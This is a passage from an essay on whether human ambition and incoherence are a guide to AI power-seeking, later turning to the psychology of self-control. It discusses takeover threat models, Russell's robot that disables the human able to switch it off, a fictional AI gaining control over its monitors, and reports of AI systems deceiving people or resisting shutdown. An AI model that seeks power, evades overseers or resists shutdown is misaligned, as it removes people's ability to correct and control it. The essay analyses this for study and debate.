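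But even the people who won power fell well short of being unified planners, as Napoleon's change of cause shows. Luck and birth also put some people in power who were no more focused than their rivals. Rare cases also matter more when a model has many copies. Amodei expects developers to have enough computing power to run millions of instances of a powerful model. If each of a million instances had an independent one-in-a-million chance of becoming a persistent power-seeker, the chance that at least one would become one is about 63 percent.

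But the instances wouldn't be independent. Amodei points out that AI systems share training methods, so they may share faults too. A million copies of one model might then contain no power-seekers, or many. And a single power-seeking copy among a million sound ones would not necessarily gain control, although Amodei warns that it might have access to technologies that favour attackers over defenders.

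Another objection is that human power comes mostly from society. Grace compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age who might struggle all day to fetch a pot of water, with Bob, an average American today who can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob owes his advantage to knowledge that other people discovered and stored, and to institutions that help people work together. Similarly, the Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years to build the atomic bomb, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann working on it.

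This affects the argument about unity as well as the one about intelligence. A president's staff remember the orders he forgets. Ministries carry out plans that no minister could keep in mind, and armies make soldiers act together even when each would rather go home. The organisation around a disunited ruler may therefore supply some of the unity he lacks. If so, his career shows that power needs little unity in the person at the top, but not that it needs little unity overall.

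Grace replies to her own objection that her best guess is that AI systems will easily surpass people at absorbing humanity's stored knowledge and at coordinating with one another, which would leave them at least as well placed as humans to gain power. They could also use existing organisations. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain puts Agent-4 in charge of its cybersecurity because it is so good at hacking, which gives Agent-4 some control over the people meant to be watching it.

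But Bob's power also depends on his society, which allows him to earn wages, own property, sign contracts and vote. Grace notes that AI systems may have none of these rights, and that their earnings may go to their owners. An AI system as muddled as a human politician could then be much less dangerous than the politician, unless people gave it similar authority or it found a way to take it.

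## Reasons to doubt that humans are a guide to machines

Critics of the risk argument point to colleagues who fetch coffee without trying to gain power. Their opponents cite Napoleon as evidence that people do seek power. Someone who thinks humans are a poor guide to machines should distrust both examples. If human ambition is an accident of evolution, the human failure to plan coherently may be one too, so anyone who dismisses tyrants as evidence needs a separate reason to be reassured by that failure.

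There are three main reasons for doubt. People may seek power because of an evolved drive that machines lack, and most people seek it only mildly. Both points favour critics of the risk argument. The third reason, that machines may become more unified than people, favours the argument.

### An evolved drive for dominance

The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker compares the fear of an AI takeover to a worry that jet planes, having outflown eagles, will one day swoop down and carry off cattle. In *We're told to fear robots* (Popular Science, 2018), he defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and says that it doesn't supply the goal. Human reasoning comes "bundled" with goals such as dominating rivals and amassing resources, he argues, because it is a product of natural selection, which is competitive. He says a designed system could just as easily resemble the shmoos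 in the comic strip *Li'l Abner*, which use their ingenuity to barbecue themselves for people to eat. Pinker repeats the argument in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, where he says that people who link intelligence with dominance are mistaking one circuit in a primate's brain for the nature of intelligence.

In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), the neuroscientist Tony Zador and Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Facebook, used evidence from other animals to argue that intelligence no more creates a drive for domination than horns do. Orangutans are among the most intelligent animals, but they live mostly alone and the females don't seek dominance. Female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, while the males often fight because only the strongest can mate. Zador and LeCun concluded that dominance-seeking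 has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence, and added that the people who seek power are rarely the most intelligent.

The elephants are the best of these examples because males and females are presumably about equally intelligent and yet behave so differently. Intelligence alone can't explain the fighting. That is consistent with the view of Bostrom and Carlsmith, who predict that an agent will seek power when it has a goal that power would serve and is able to notice this. An orangutan that lives alone and finds its own food has little use for followers, so its lack of interest in dominance fits their account too.

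The article started a public argument, which *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long warned about badly chosen objectives, described a toy problem in which a robot gets a reward only for fetching coffee. A human might switch the robot off first, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. Suppose the human would intervene with probability p and nothing else can go wrong. If the robot leaves the human alone, its chance of delivering the coffee is 1 − p. If it presses the button, it is certain to succeed, so pressing is the best plan however small p is. The robot doesn't need hatred, a survival instinct or a desire for power to choose this plan.

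Zador asked why this would be the best plan, since real humans might retaliate or build other robots to protect themselves. If q is the probability that pressing the button leads to retaliation that stops the coffee from arriving, the robot should press only when q is smaller than p. For a robot that people can easily overpower, q could be much larger than p. Russell answered that he had only meant to show that dangerous behaviour doesn't require built-in emotions. The toy problem does show that, but Zador was right that we can't infer from it what a real robot would do.

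LeCun objected that instrumental goals influence behaviour much more weakly than hardwired ones. He said that the robot's interest in self-preservation would disappear once it had delivered the coffee. An agent has no reason to keep pursuing a means that has stopped being useful, whereas a man who loves power may cling to office even when he has no further use for it. But while a means is useful, an agent can want it as strongly as the goal it serves. LeCun's own account of society depends on this. He said that laws restrain people by giving them instrumental goals, such as not stealing so as to avoid punishment, which wouldn't work on many people if instrumental goals were always weak.

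LeCun also thought that engineers would build in safeguards, as they put brakes in cars. Pinker goes further and says that intelligence includes choosing well among conflicting goals, so a brilliant system told to maintain the water level behind a dam wouldn't flood a town. This is hard to reconcile with his claim that being smart is not the same as wanting something. A system can weigh only the goals it has, so it could know that the townspeople would object and flood the town anyway, unless protecting them was one of its goals. Someone has to give it that goal, and the debaters disagreed about how reliably anyone could. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio suggested that LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9 percent chance of success and that Russell would not.

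Russell's example shows that an agent can seek power without a drive for it, but his robot is a perfectly unified planner. The humans in the argument from human example are far from unified, and a drive for power may keep them seeking it, as planning does for the robot. A politician who forgets his promises and changes parties may still pursue office every day because he loves having it. Without that love, he might be too disunited to pursue anything for long. If so, we can learn little from ambitious but disunited humans about disunited machines that lack the drive.

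Machines might acquire an intrinsic drive for power in training, as shard theory allows. Carlsmith mentions an intrinsic drive towards power or survival as one possible reading of experiments in which AI systems deceived people or resisted shutdown. But he thinks the systems were mostly pursuing easily recognisable goals, such as completing the task or being helpful. It is also less settled than Pinker suggests whether people want power for its own sake, and psychologists have studied this question by experiment.

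### Wanting money without robbing banks

Even if humans are a good guide, most of them seek power only modestly. Thorstad distinguishes three claims that arguments for AI takeover tend to run together:

- **Goal Realization:** Certain things, such as power, would raise an agent's chances of achieving its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- **Goal Pursuit:** A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
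- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

The first two claims hold for people and money, since money helps with most human goals and most people pursue it to some extent. But few people would rob a bank, and hardly anyone tries to gain permanent control over humanity. Thorstad thinks this is partly because they would expect to fail, but also because most people don't find ruling the world appealing. Human behaviour therefore supports Goal Pursuit but gives little support to Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, which the risk argument needs.

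How reassuring this is depends on why people hold back. In an essay criticising *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he wrote shortly before joining Anthropic, Carlsmith separates several motives that affect whether an AI system would try to seize power. They are how much it wants what power would bring, how content it is with the best alternative, how averse it is to the methods required, and how much it minds failing. Its available options matter as well. As a rough simplification, an agent with these motives would make the attempt when

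p × G > (1 − p) × L + I,

where p is its chance of success, G is what it would gain compared with its best peaceful alternative, L is what it would lose by failing, and I is its aversion to the methods.

Suppose G is 100, L is 50 and I is zero. With a 1 percent chance of success, the left side is 1 and the right side is 49.5, so the agent doesn't attempt a takeover. With a 99 percent chance, the left side is 99 and the right side is 0.5, so it does, even though its values are the same. But if I is 200, the agent won't try even when it is certain to succeed.

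Fear of punishment is an unreliable way to restrain a very capable machine. Grace observes that particularly evil people usually do nothing too objectionable, because it isn't in their interests. She expects such incentives to work on a narrower range of values in more capable creatures. It is also unclear what would count as punishing a program. Prison takes away years that a person would have enjoyed, but there is little to take away from a copy of a model that doesn't mind being shut down.

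Lack of opportunity raises a different problem, because people can control some of a machine's opportunities, for example by keeping it off the internet or denying it the authority to spend money. Carlsmith thinks the classic argument assumes that such restrictions will fail so badly that a system could take over very easily and in many different ways. He thinks this is a poor assumption for systems of intermediate ability, which he hopes will help researchers make later ones safe. The restrictions might matter much less for a system far more capable than whoever enforces them.

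Competing values are the restraint most likely to survive a large increase in power. They stop Thorstad from robbing the bank, since he would refuse even if he could get away with it. A machine would hold back for similar reasons only if its training had given it similar values. Thorstad argues that training can go somewhat wrong without removing this restraint. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would have a faulty goal but be harmless. To cause a catastrophe, a system would have to give far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people, or value something else so much that the amount it could realistically get outweighed that harm.

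Thorstad finds no example of training going that badly wrong. In one experiment, an agent trained to open chests with keys came to value the keys themselves. In places with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad replies that this was a very simple system, and that any current language model can explain why hoarding keys would be a mistake. He also asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that he calls far from the best, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It listed sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave moral reasons.

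This shows that the model knew the right answer in a conversation, but not what it would do in the middle of a long task if a harmful shortcut were available. A new cashier who says he would never steal may be telling the truth, but his employer learns more by leaving him alone with the till. Carlsmith agrees that a system can understand honesty without being motivated by it, but he thinks AI systems are more likely to acquire humanlike motives because they learn concepts like honesty early in training, before their motives take their final form.

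Carlsmith also describes how values of this kind can fail. If someone tells an AI system to make money without breaking the law, the restriction makes its job harder. A powerful system may look for legal actions that are nearly as harmful as the illegal ones, as people do with tax rules. Safety researchers call this the "nearest unblocked neighbor" problem. Carlsmith points out that the same reasoning would apply to a system that met human ideals of virtue, if it had enough routes to power. The worry then comes more from those routes than from anything inhuman in the system's values.

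Human restraint favours the critics of the risk argument, though it doesn't prove that machines will be safe. It favours them because defenders who argue that ordinary ambition would lead machines to seek world domination must explain why machines would lack the restraints that hold people back.

### Machines that stay on target

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, gives a reason to expect machines to become more unified as they become more useful. His *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* responds to people who are reassured by how little language models seem to want. He says an AI system wants an outcome "in the behaviorist sense" if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. A chess program wants checkmate in this sense, whether or not it feels anything, because it gets there however its opponent moves. We wouldn't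 normally say that a blender wants to blend apples, but we might if it spat out some oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

Soares argues that long projects require this kind of wanting. A team designing a new engine will meet problems that nobody foresaw, such as a part that melts, a supplier that goes bankrupt, or a test whose results make no sense. Each time, the team has to work out what happened, find a way round it and carry on with the same engine. If they switched to a different project after every setback, they would never finish anything. A machine that could do this work alone would have to return to its target just as persistently, and from the outside it would look as if it wanted the engine built.

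Soares admits that this is almost a tautology, but its consequence is easy to miss. One reviewer of his essay imagined investors complaining that language models can't found and run companies as Jeff Bezos did, while other people feel relieved that the models don't pursue long-term goals of their own. Both groups are describing the same limitation, which companies are trying to remove. If the companies succeed, the second group will no longer have that reason to feel relieved.

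Coherence may be something that tasks require rather than a fixed trait of the mind performing them. If so, how consistent a machine must be at work depends on how long and difficult the work is, and inconsistency in people's lives is weak evidence of it. A novelist who manages her money badly still has to keep the plot of her seven-volume series consistent, and so would an AI system writing the same series.

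Soares also claims that the target a system keeps returning to needn't be the one its developers trained it for, though he says he offers even less argument for this. Similarly, evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but they invented birth control. Soares fears that a machine with the wrong target would treat an attempt to shut it down as another obstacle.

The same reviewer saw three ways this might be avoided. A system might have goals both to finish its task and to act with integrity, and integrity could be strong enough to prevail when they conflict. Its goals might take a form that wouldn't favor betrayal in new situations. Or people could choose not to build systems that pursue long-term goals on their own, despite the commercial pressure. The possibility of integrity is a direct answer to Soares, because a person can pursue a career for forty years without being willing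 to kill for it.

An AI system may also persist in a task without keeping its goal after the task ends. Carlsmith sees commercial reasons to want AI systems that work towards results over several years, but none to want systems that care about the whole future of the universe. He adds that a system trained to follow instructions might pursue a distant result only because someone asked it to, and that different copies would receive different requests. Soares's argument gives reason to expect persistence within a project, but it doesn't explain why all the copies would share a lasting aim.

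### Pressure to remove inconsistency

A more general reason to expect unity is that inconsistency is wasteful. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), Grace imagines a program called Assistant-Bot that arranges your gym membership. It signs you up for $5 a week, then upgrades you to $7 a week for extra morning classes, then accepts a discount of $1 a week for using the gym only in the evening. You now pay $6 a week and can't attend the morning classes. The bot wants you to have both a good membership and money, but it weighs these differently each time it compares two offers. It therefore has reason, by its own standards, to make the weights consistent.

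Grace sees three ways in which the disadvantages of inconsistency could make agents more coherent. An agent might notice its inconsistencies and correct them, its designers or its training might correct them, or coherent agents might outcompete the others. Machines are much more exposed than people to correction by designers, because a company can retrain a bot that keeps overspending, while an employer can't rewire a human assistant. Grace expects more coherent agents to pursue their goals more forcefully, because an agent that works for something one day and against it the next wastes effort.

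Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued that we can't infer anything about an agent's behaviour from its coherence alone. A creature that does nothing but twitch on the ground perfectly maximises a utility function that gives 1 to any history of the world in which it makes exactly those twitches and 0 to every other history. Similarly, someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home hasn't contradicted herself, since she may have wanted a trip. Any behaviour maximises some utility function, and plenty of behaviour isn't directed at a goal in the ordinary sense. So even if an agent maximises expected utility, we can't infer that it pursues goals, much less that it seeks power.

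The logic is hard to fault. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* accepts it, and *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* calls it technically sound but objects that it overlooks a connection between coherence and goals. The logic leaves a gap in any argument that goes straight from mathematical consistency to danger. Even if Omohundro is right that advanced systems will develop utility functions, the argument works only if those functions concern things in the world that power could affect.

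Grace replies that coherence could make some behaviour more likely without ruling anything out. She also denies that an agent is coherent just because an observer can invent a function that fits its behaviour. She imagines two parked cars with a couple in each. One couple is enjoying sitting there. The other can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea, and neither person will give in. The cars look the same from outside, but the second couple will probably drive off once they resolve their disagreement. The twitching creature might likewise have preferences that its twitching fails to serve. If it could notice this, it would have reason to stop.

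She also guesses that an agent that becomes more consistent will usually end up with values close to those it started with. A creature that sometimes values a red ball at ten blue balls and sometimes at fifteen is more likely to settle on twelve than to develop an unrelated desire, such as riding a dolphin. AI systems that begin by caring about money or clicks would then probably become better at getting them. This is a good answer to Shah about what sort of machines to expect, but it depends on the pressure toward consistency being strong enough to matter.

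Grace doesn't claim to know how strong the pressure toward coherence is. In her example, a creature with circular preferences about fruit tries to correct them and ends up with preferences that are just as circular. Carlsmith, like Bostrom, points out that the strength of the pressure depends on how much an agent actually loses by being inconsistent. He also notes that the coherence theorems don't refer to time, so even strong pressure might give a machine a single ranking of outcomes without giving it stable goals.

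The pressure toward coherence seems weak, since hundreds of thousands of years haven't made people coherent. In *Accuracy and Coherence*, written for the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, Thorstad calls it a puzzle that the most sophisticated creatures on Earth are also the least coherent, when an incoherent rat would be a noteworthy finding. This may be partly because a rat has fewer beliefs and preferences that could contradict one another.

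But humans may be a misleading test. Grace notes that well-designed computers have already done things that took humans hundreds of thousands of years of biological and cultural evolution. She also suggests that hypocrisy can benefit a social animal, in which case evolution may have favoured some of our inconsistency. A company selling an AI assistant has much less reason to want an inconsistent one.

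## Conflict within the person

A medical student decides on Thursday to study on Friday night for a test on Saturday. When Friday comes she goes to a party, and by Sunday she regrets it. Psychologists, economists and philosophers explain lapses like this in different ways, and each explanation conflicts with a different part of the idea that a person is a unified planner. She may have gone without really thinking about it. She may contain rivals who want different things, or she may want one thing on Thursday and another on Friday. Or she may have known as she went that she was making a mistake. These divisions would disrupt a long campaign for power to very different degrees, some hardly at all.

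### Fast and slow thinking

Dual-process theory, which Güss and Powell (2026) count among the most influential theories in cognitive psychology, distinguishes fast, effortless thinking from slow, effortful thinking. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman (2012), in *Two Systems in the Mind*, illustrated the difference with two calculations. The answer to 2 + 2 comes to mind without effort. To work out 17 × 24, most people have to follow a procedure they learned at school and remember the partial results, which would be unsafe to do while turning left into traffic. Kahneman called the two kinds of thinking System 1 and System 2 but apologised for the names, saying that the systems are "fictitious characters" that don't occupy separate parts of the brain. He used the names because people find it easier to think about agents than about types of process, but they can also make it sound as if each system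 has its own will.

Fast thinking can make people inconsistent without giving them rival goals. Kahneman described a study in which one group said how much they would pay for travel insurance that paid $100,000 if they died for any reason. Another group priced a policy that paid the same amount only if they died in a terrorist incident. The second group offered much more, although the first policy covers everything the second does. He explained that insurance is hard to price, so people go by how afraid they are, and terrorism frightens them more than death in general. Their valuations depend on how the risk is described, so they lack a single ranking of outcomes in the strict sense. But buyers of either policy presumably share the goal of providing for their families.

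In *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, Evans and Stanovich (2013) wrote of Type 1 and Type 2 processes instead of two systems. A Type 1 process runs by itself once something triggers it. A Type 2 process needs working memory, the small store that holds what a person is currently thinking about, and lets her imagine situations without confusing them with the real one. They say that other familiar contrasts, such as fast and slow or unconscious and conscious, often accompany this difference but aren't part of the definition. On their account, Type 1 processes supply a default answer, which Type 2 thinking sometimes corrects.

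Some of the evidence comes from logic puzzles. In one, researchers told participants that no addictive things are inexpensive and some cigarettes are inexpensive, and asked whether it follows that some addictive things are not cigarettes. It doesn't follow, but 71 percent said it did, probably because the conclusion is true. Only 10 percent accepted an equally invalid argument for the false conclusion that some millionaires are not rich. In later experiments, people who had to answer quickly relied more on what they already believed and less on logic. Evans and Stanovich point out that if the time limit had only made the task harder, people should have guessed more at random.

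If this account is right, people often don't search for the best means to their goals, as a unified planner would. They act on the first answer that comes to mind and only sometimes look for others. It is less clear that they also have competing goals. Evans and Stanovich say that automatic processes pursue "short-leashed goals" unless something overrides them, so there is some conflict, but these goals are narrow and tied to particular triggers. They can interrupt a person's plan, as when a general stops work to slap at a mosquito, without giving him a rival plan.

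Other psychologists doubt that thinking comes in two types. In "The Mythical Number Two" (2018), David Melnikoff and John Bargh attacked the common assumption that automatic processes are all unconscious, unintentional, uncontrollable and efficient, while deliberate ones are the opposite. *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning*, an essay on an online forum, relays several of their counterexamples. A skilled typist doesn't consciously direct her fingers, but she starts typing only when she intends to. People who hear that a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and that the bat costs $1 more than the ball, almost always think first that the ball costs 10 cents. They can't help thinking of this wrong answer, but it occurs to them only because they are trying to solve the problem.

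Five psychologists, including Evans and Stanovich, replied that dual-process theory needs only one defining difference between its two types of thinking, so the other listed features don't have to go together. Melnikoff and Bargh answered in *The Insidious Number Two* (2018) that a difference which correlates with nothing else predicts nothing. They also quoted passages in which their opponents still used the old lists to describe the two types. Melnikoff and Bargh seem right that the popular version is too neat, but their examples don't refute the narrower claim that some thinking depends on working memory and some doesn't.

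In *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking* (2023), Wim De Neys questions whether people need deliberation to reach the answers that psychologists attribute to it. In one kind of experiment, participants answer a problem immediately, under time pressure or while memorising something else, and then answer it again with time to think. Those who get the second answer right usually got the first one right too. In one of the largest studies of such problems, restricting deliberation reduced accuracy only from 62 to 52 percent. De Neys concedes that no experiment can guarantee that participants did not deliberate at all.

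De Neys also finds a logical problem in the idea that people start deliberating when the deliberate answer conflicts with the intuitive one. A person can't notice that conflict until she has deliberated. A third system that compared the two answers would also have to wait for the deliberate one, and deliberating all the time would waste the effort that intuition is supposed to save. He proposes instead that several intuitions compete, and that people deliberate when none is clearly the strongest. He leaves open whether intuition and deliberation differ in kind or only in degree.

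The forum essay suggests that deliberation consists largely of automatic steps linked through working memory. Someone multiplying 17 by 24 may see at once that 10 × 24 is 240, store that result, and go on to the next step. If deliberation works this way, there is no separate rational person inside whose ambition could differ from the intuitive one's. Automatic thinking can also serve an ambition well. Kahneman notes that strong moves simply occur to a chess master, and an experienced politician may remember names and sense the mood of a room just as easily.

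### The planner and the doer

The economist Richard Thaler once took a bowl of cashews away from his dinner guests before they could spoil their appetites, and they were pleased. He uses this story to introduce a model of self-control in an essay for the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business. Standard economic theory can't easily explain the guests' reaction, because a person who always chooses what is best for her could have just left the cashews alone, so she gains nothing from losing the option to eat them.

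Thaler and Shefrin (1981), in *An Economic Theory of Self-Control*, modelled a person as an organisation with a farsighted planner and a shortsighted doer. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2017), explaining its decision to award Thaler the Nobel prize in economics, described the self-control problem as failing to carry out the best plan even when one can work out what it is. Shefrin (2025) compares the planner and doer with Kahneman's two systems. But the planner-doer model is a stronger claim than dual-process theory, because the planner and the doer want different things.

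In a working paper with the same title, Shefrin and Thaler (1978) divide a life into T periods and give each period its own doer. The doer for period t decides how much to spend in that period and cares only about the pleasure it brings, Z(t). The planner cares about the whole series, V(Z(1), Z(2), …, Z(T)), but does none of the spending. Unrestrained, the first doer would borrow against the person's entire future income and spend everything at once.

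The planner can respond in two ways. It can limit the doer's options, for instance by buying an annuity that pays a fixed amount each year or by forbidding all borrowing. Or it can change what the doer enjoys, which Shefrin and Thaler illustrate with guilt. Someone who feels guilty about spending will spend less, but she will also get less enjoyment from what she buys. The planner therefore adds guilt only until the harm to the present doer equals the benefit to later ones. Even a well-managed person is worse off than a unified planner with the same income.

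Shefrin and Thaler compare this with a bank whose owner used to interview loan applicants himself. He hires an employee who judges people equally well but doesn't keep the profits, and so may become lazy or dishonest. The owner might then ban interviews and rely on a cruder credit score. People seem to impose crude rules on themselves for similar reasons. In the 1970s, many students turned down subsidised loans at 3 percent, although they could have put the money in a savings account for a guaranteed profit. Shefrin and Thaler suggest that these students had a rule against borrowing.

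The model has no single controller, since the planner has the long-term goals while the doers make the choices. It also has no single ranking of outcomes. Following Donald McIntosh, Shefrin and Thaler distinguish between purposes that change over time and purposes that conflict at the same moment. They think self-control requires the second kind. But their evidence doesn't establish this, because someone whose wishes change predictably could also ask her host to remove the nuts, even if she never wanted two incompatible things at once.

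A power-seeker divided into a planner and a doer would struggle with unpleasant tasks whose benefits came only later, such as ten years of dull committee work. But both would favor a rally that was fun and won votes.

### Plans that reverse themselves

Economists also explain broken plans without a planner and a doer. In the 1950s, Robert Strotz showed that a person can make a perfectly sensible plan and later want to abandon it even though she has learned nothing new. David Laibson, an economist at Harvard, popularised a simple formula for this in the 1990s. A person with present bias values a course of action at

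U = u(now) + β Σ δ^k u(k periods later), summed over k = 1, 2, 3 and so on.

Here u is the benefit or cost in each period. The factor δ represents ordinary impatience and applies once for each period of delay. The factor β reduces all future benefits and costs by the same proportion, however distant they are. If β is 1, there is no present bias.

Suppose the medical student has β = 0.5 and δ = 1. Studying on Friday will cost her 6 units of enjoyment, and doing well in the test on Saturday will bring her 10. On Thursday both are in the future, so studying is worth

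0.5 × (−6 + 10) = +2,

and she plans to study. On Friday the cost has arrived but the benefit hasn't, so studying is worth

−6 + 0.5 × 10 = −1,

and she goes to the party.

Ordinary impatience wouldn't have this effect. If β were 1 and δ were 0.9, studying would be worth −6 + 9 = +3 on Friday and 0.9 × 3 = +2.7 on Thursday. An extra day of waiting reduces the cost and the benefit by the same proportion, so it can't turn a good plan into a bad one. Strotz found that plans are generally free of such reversals only if people discount the future at a constant rate.

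The student has a single ranking and a single controller at every moment. Her ranking is unstable only in a narrow sense. Throughout the week, she wants good marks and pleasant evenings, but how she ranks the same two ways to spend Friday depends on the day she considers them. She doesn't have a short horizon, because with δ = 1 she gives a benefit thirty years away as much weight as one the day after tomorrow.

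Present bias can make a person repeatedly put off acting on a long-term plan. Suppose a student who plans to become a surgeon has a test every Saturday. Each Friday, she values studying that night at −1 and studying the following Friday at +2, so she goes out and sincerely intends to start next week. She could do this for years without giving up her plan. A would-be dictator with the same bias might put off the dangerous part of his coup forever.

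But the bias stops only plans whose unpleasant part comes early and is large enough. If the unpleasantness of studying were 4 instead of 6, studying would be worth −4 + 5 = +1 to her on Friday night, and she would do it. A politician who enjoys giving speeches and plotting against rivals may find most steps towards power rewarding as he takes them, so he could keep climbing for forty years with a β of 0.5.

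Laibson tested the idea on household finances. Harvard Magazine's *Purse Strings of the Heart* describes how many Americans pay very high interest on credit-card debt while their long-term investments earn much less. Laibson simulated households that discount the near future especially steeply, and looked for the version that best matched existing data on spending and saving. A good match shows that present bias could produce this behaviour, but people might also borrow on their cards because they misunderstand interest. How strong the bias is in most people is an empirical question.

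The formula also doesn't show that the Thursday plan is the right one. Shefrin and Thaler imagine a man who prefers fish for dinner when he shops at three o'clock but prefers meat when he sits down to eat. If he foresees this, he has no obvious reason to buy fish. A diner who always orders too much when he is hungry and can smell the kitchen is different, because he considers his earlier, calmer preference the better guide. People have a reason to restrain their later selves only if they judge the earlier preference to be better in this way.

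### Acting against one's own judgement

The present-biased student does what looks best to her on Friday, whereas in a case of akrasia she goes into the party while still thinking that she ought to go home and study. In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates argues that this can't happen, because nobody willingly does what they believe is worse. Aristotle replied in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that it plainly seems to happen, and tried to explain how.

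Aristotle answered that a person can have knowledge without using it. A drunk man can recite a philosopher's verses without understanding them, and someone in the grip of appetite may say "I shouldn't" in much the same way. Aristotle distinguished people who deliberate but fail to stick to their conclusion from impetuous people, who never deliberate. He contrasted both with the self-indulgent, who pursue pleasure by choice and have no regrets. His account fits the impetuous student better than the one who stands at the door, sober, and clearly explains why she should leave.

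Donald Davidson tried to account for such clear-eyed cases in "How Is Weakness of the Will Possible?" (1970). He began with three claims that are each plausible but seem to contradict one another:

1. If someone wants to do x more than y and believes she is free to do either, she will do x if she intentionally does either of them.
2. If she judges that x would be better than y, she wants to do x more than y.
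3. People sometimes intentionally do y although they judge that x would be better.

Davidson's solution was to distinguish two judgements. The student judges that studying is better in light of all the reasons she has considered, but her action expresses an unconditional judgement that going to the party is better. She hasn't contradicted herself, because the first judgement is only about what her reasons support and doesn't entail that studying is better unconditionally. But she has broken the principle of rationality that people should do what all their available reasons favour. Many philosophers think Davidson left out the hardest case, in which someone concludes unconditionally that she should study and goes to the party anyway.

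On this account she has worked out a ranking, but it doesn't control what she does. Davidson also showed that the impulse that defeats judgement needn't be selfish or shortsighted. He imagined lying in bed and remembering that he hadn't brushed his teeth. Missing one night would do no harm and getting up might spoil his sleep, so he judged that, all things considered, he should stay in bed. But he felt so strongly that he ought to brush his teeth that he got up. Neither present bias nor a pleasure-seeking doer explains this very well. Davidson later argued in "Paradoxes of Irrationality" (1982) that such behaviour makes sense only if the mind has partly independent divisions.

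In "Intention and Weakness of Will" (1999), Richard Holton argues that akrasia and weakness of will are different. He thinks people are weak-willed when they too readily abandon a resolution, which is an intention formed to withstand an expected temptation. A man who believes he should stop eating meat, but has never resolved to stop, acts against his judgement when he orders a steak. On Holton's view he isn't weak-willed, because he hasn't broken a resolution. The student, who resolved to study, might persuade herself by Friday evening that friendship matters more than marks. Going to the party would then agree with her current judgement, but she would be weak-willed because she gave up her resolution so easily.

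Holton and Joshua May later asked ordinary people about such cases and concluded that the everyday idea of weakness of will draws on both failures. The distinction still matters for long plans, because someone who slips once can carry on the next day, while someone who has given up the resolution may not.

### How divided people keep to long plans

Since people do finish medical school, they must have ways to overcome these weaknesses. The simplest is to arrange things so that a later self has no choice. Ulysses had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Shefrin and Thaler mention gamblers who bring only as much cash as they are prepared to lose and tell their friends not to lend them more, whatever they say later. They also cite Christmas clubs, savings accounts that for many years paid no interest. Savers used them anyway, apparently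 because the accounts kept the money out of reach.

The medical student would accept such a device too. On Thursday, studying is worth +2 to her, but she can foresee that she won't do it, so she should be willing to give up anything less than 2 units immediately to have someone lock her in the library on Friday. She could also promise to pay a friend if she goes to the party. If she has to pay on the spot, a penalty of slightly more than 1 is enough to change her decision on Friday. If she can pay the next day, the penalty must be more than 2, because she will count only half of it. This is why Shefrin and Thaler stress rewards and penalties that take effect quickly. They describe college basketball players who had signed professional contracts and asked for a clause promising a large bonus as soon as they graduated.

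Devices like these often need outside help, which can be expensive. It is also hard to specify every exception in advance, such as a friend's medical emergency on Friday night. And people can undo many of these devices. An annuity won't prevent overspending if its owner can borrow against it.

The psychiatrist George Ainslie (2015) describes a method that needs no outside help. A person adopts a personal rule and treats today's choice as a test case for similar choices later. Suppose the student believes that her decision this Friday will also settle what she does on one similar Friday in the future. The cost and benefit of that later occasion are both still ahead, so together they are worth 0.5 × (−6 + 10), or 0.5 × 4. Studying tonight is now worth

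−1 + 0.5 × 4 = +1,

and she stays at home. Her present bias hasn't changed, and nobody has locked her in.

Ainslie compares this to a repeated prisoner's dilemma between a person and her future selves. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by cheating whatever the other does, but both do worse if both cheat than if both cooperate. To this Friday's student, partying tonight and studying next time is worth +2, studying both times +1, partying both times 0, and studying only tonight −1. If every Friday's student leaves the studying to the next one, she never studies. Unlike an ordinary opponent, though, next Friday's student can't punish this Friday's. She can only lose confidence in the rule and stop keeping it.

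The method therefore depends on the student believing that studying tonight makes her more likely to study next time. If it raises that chance by r, studying tonight is worth −1 + 2r, so r must be more than 0.5. If she sees tonight as a test case for ten later Fridays, the value is −1 + 20r, and r only has to be more than 0.05 for each one. A rule that covers many occasions is therefore easier to keep than one that covers two, as long as she keeps seeing the occasions as one series.

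The belief can fail in opposite ways. If she has broken the rule so often that she expects to break it again whatever she does tonight, r is zero and she has no reason to make the effort. But r is also zero if she is certain she will study next week whatever she does tonight, so too much confidence in her future willpower can lead her to keep choosing parties over studying.

Rules also fail through exceptions. If tonight is a close friend's birthday, the student may decide that it isn't a test case, and she can probably find something special about most Fridays. This is a reason to prefer rules with a clear boundary, such as "no alcohol", which is much harder to reinterpret than "not too much alcohol". But strict rules have a drawback, because a person afraid to make any exception may study through her sister's wedding. A single lapse can also do far more damage than the lost evening, since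 she may conclude that the rule no longer holds.

The philosopher Michael Bratman questioned whether the belief is always reasonable. If studying tonight would strengthen a habit or her trust in herself, it makes later study more likely. But tonight's choice may only be evidence of what sort of person she is, in which case studying to improve the evidence would be like carrying an umbrella to make it rain. Shefrin and Thaler discuss an earlier version of Ainslie's idea and think it depends on good habits getting easier with practice and being very easy to break. That seems true of smoking and dieting but may not be true of decisions that come up once every few years.

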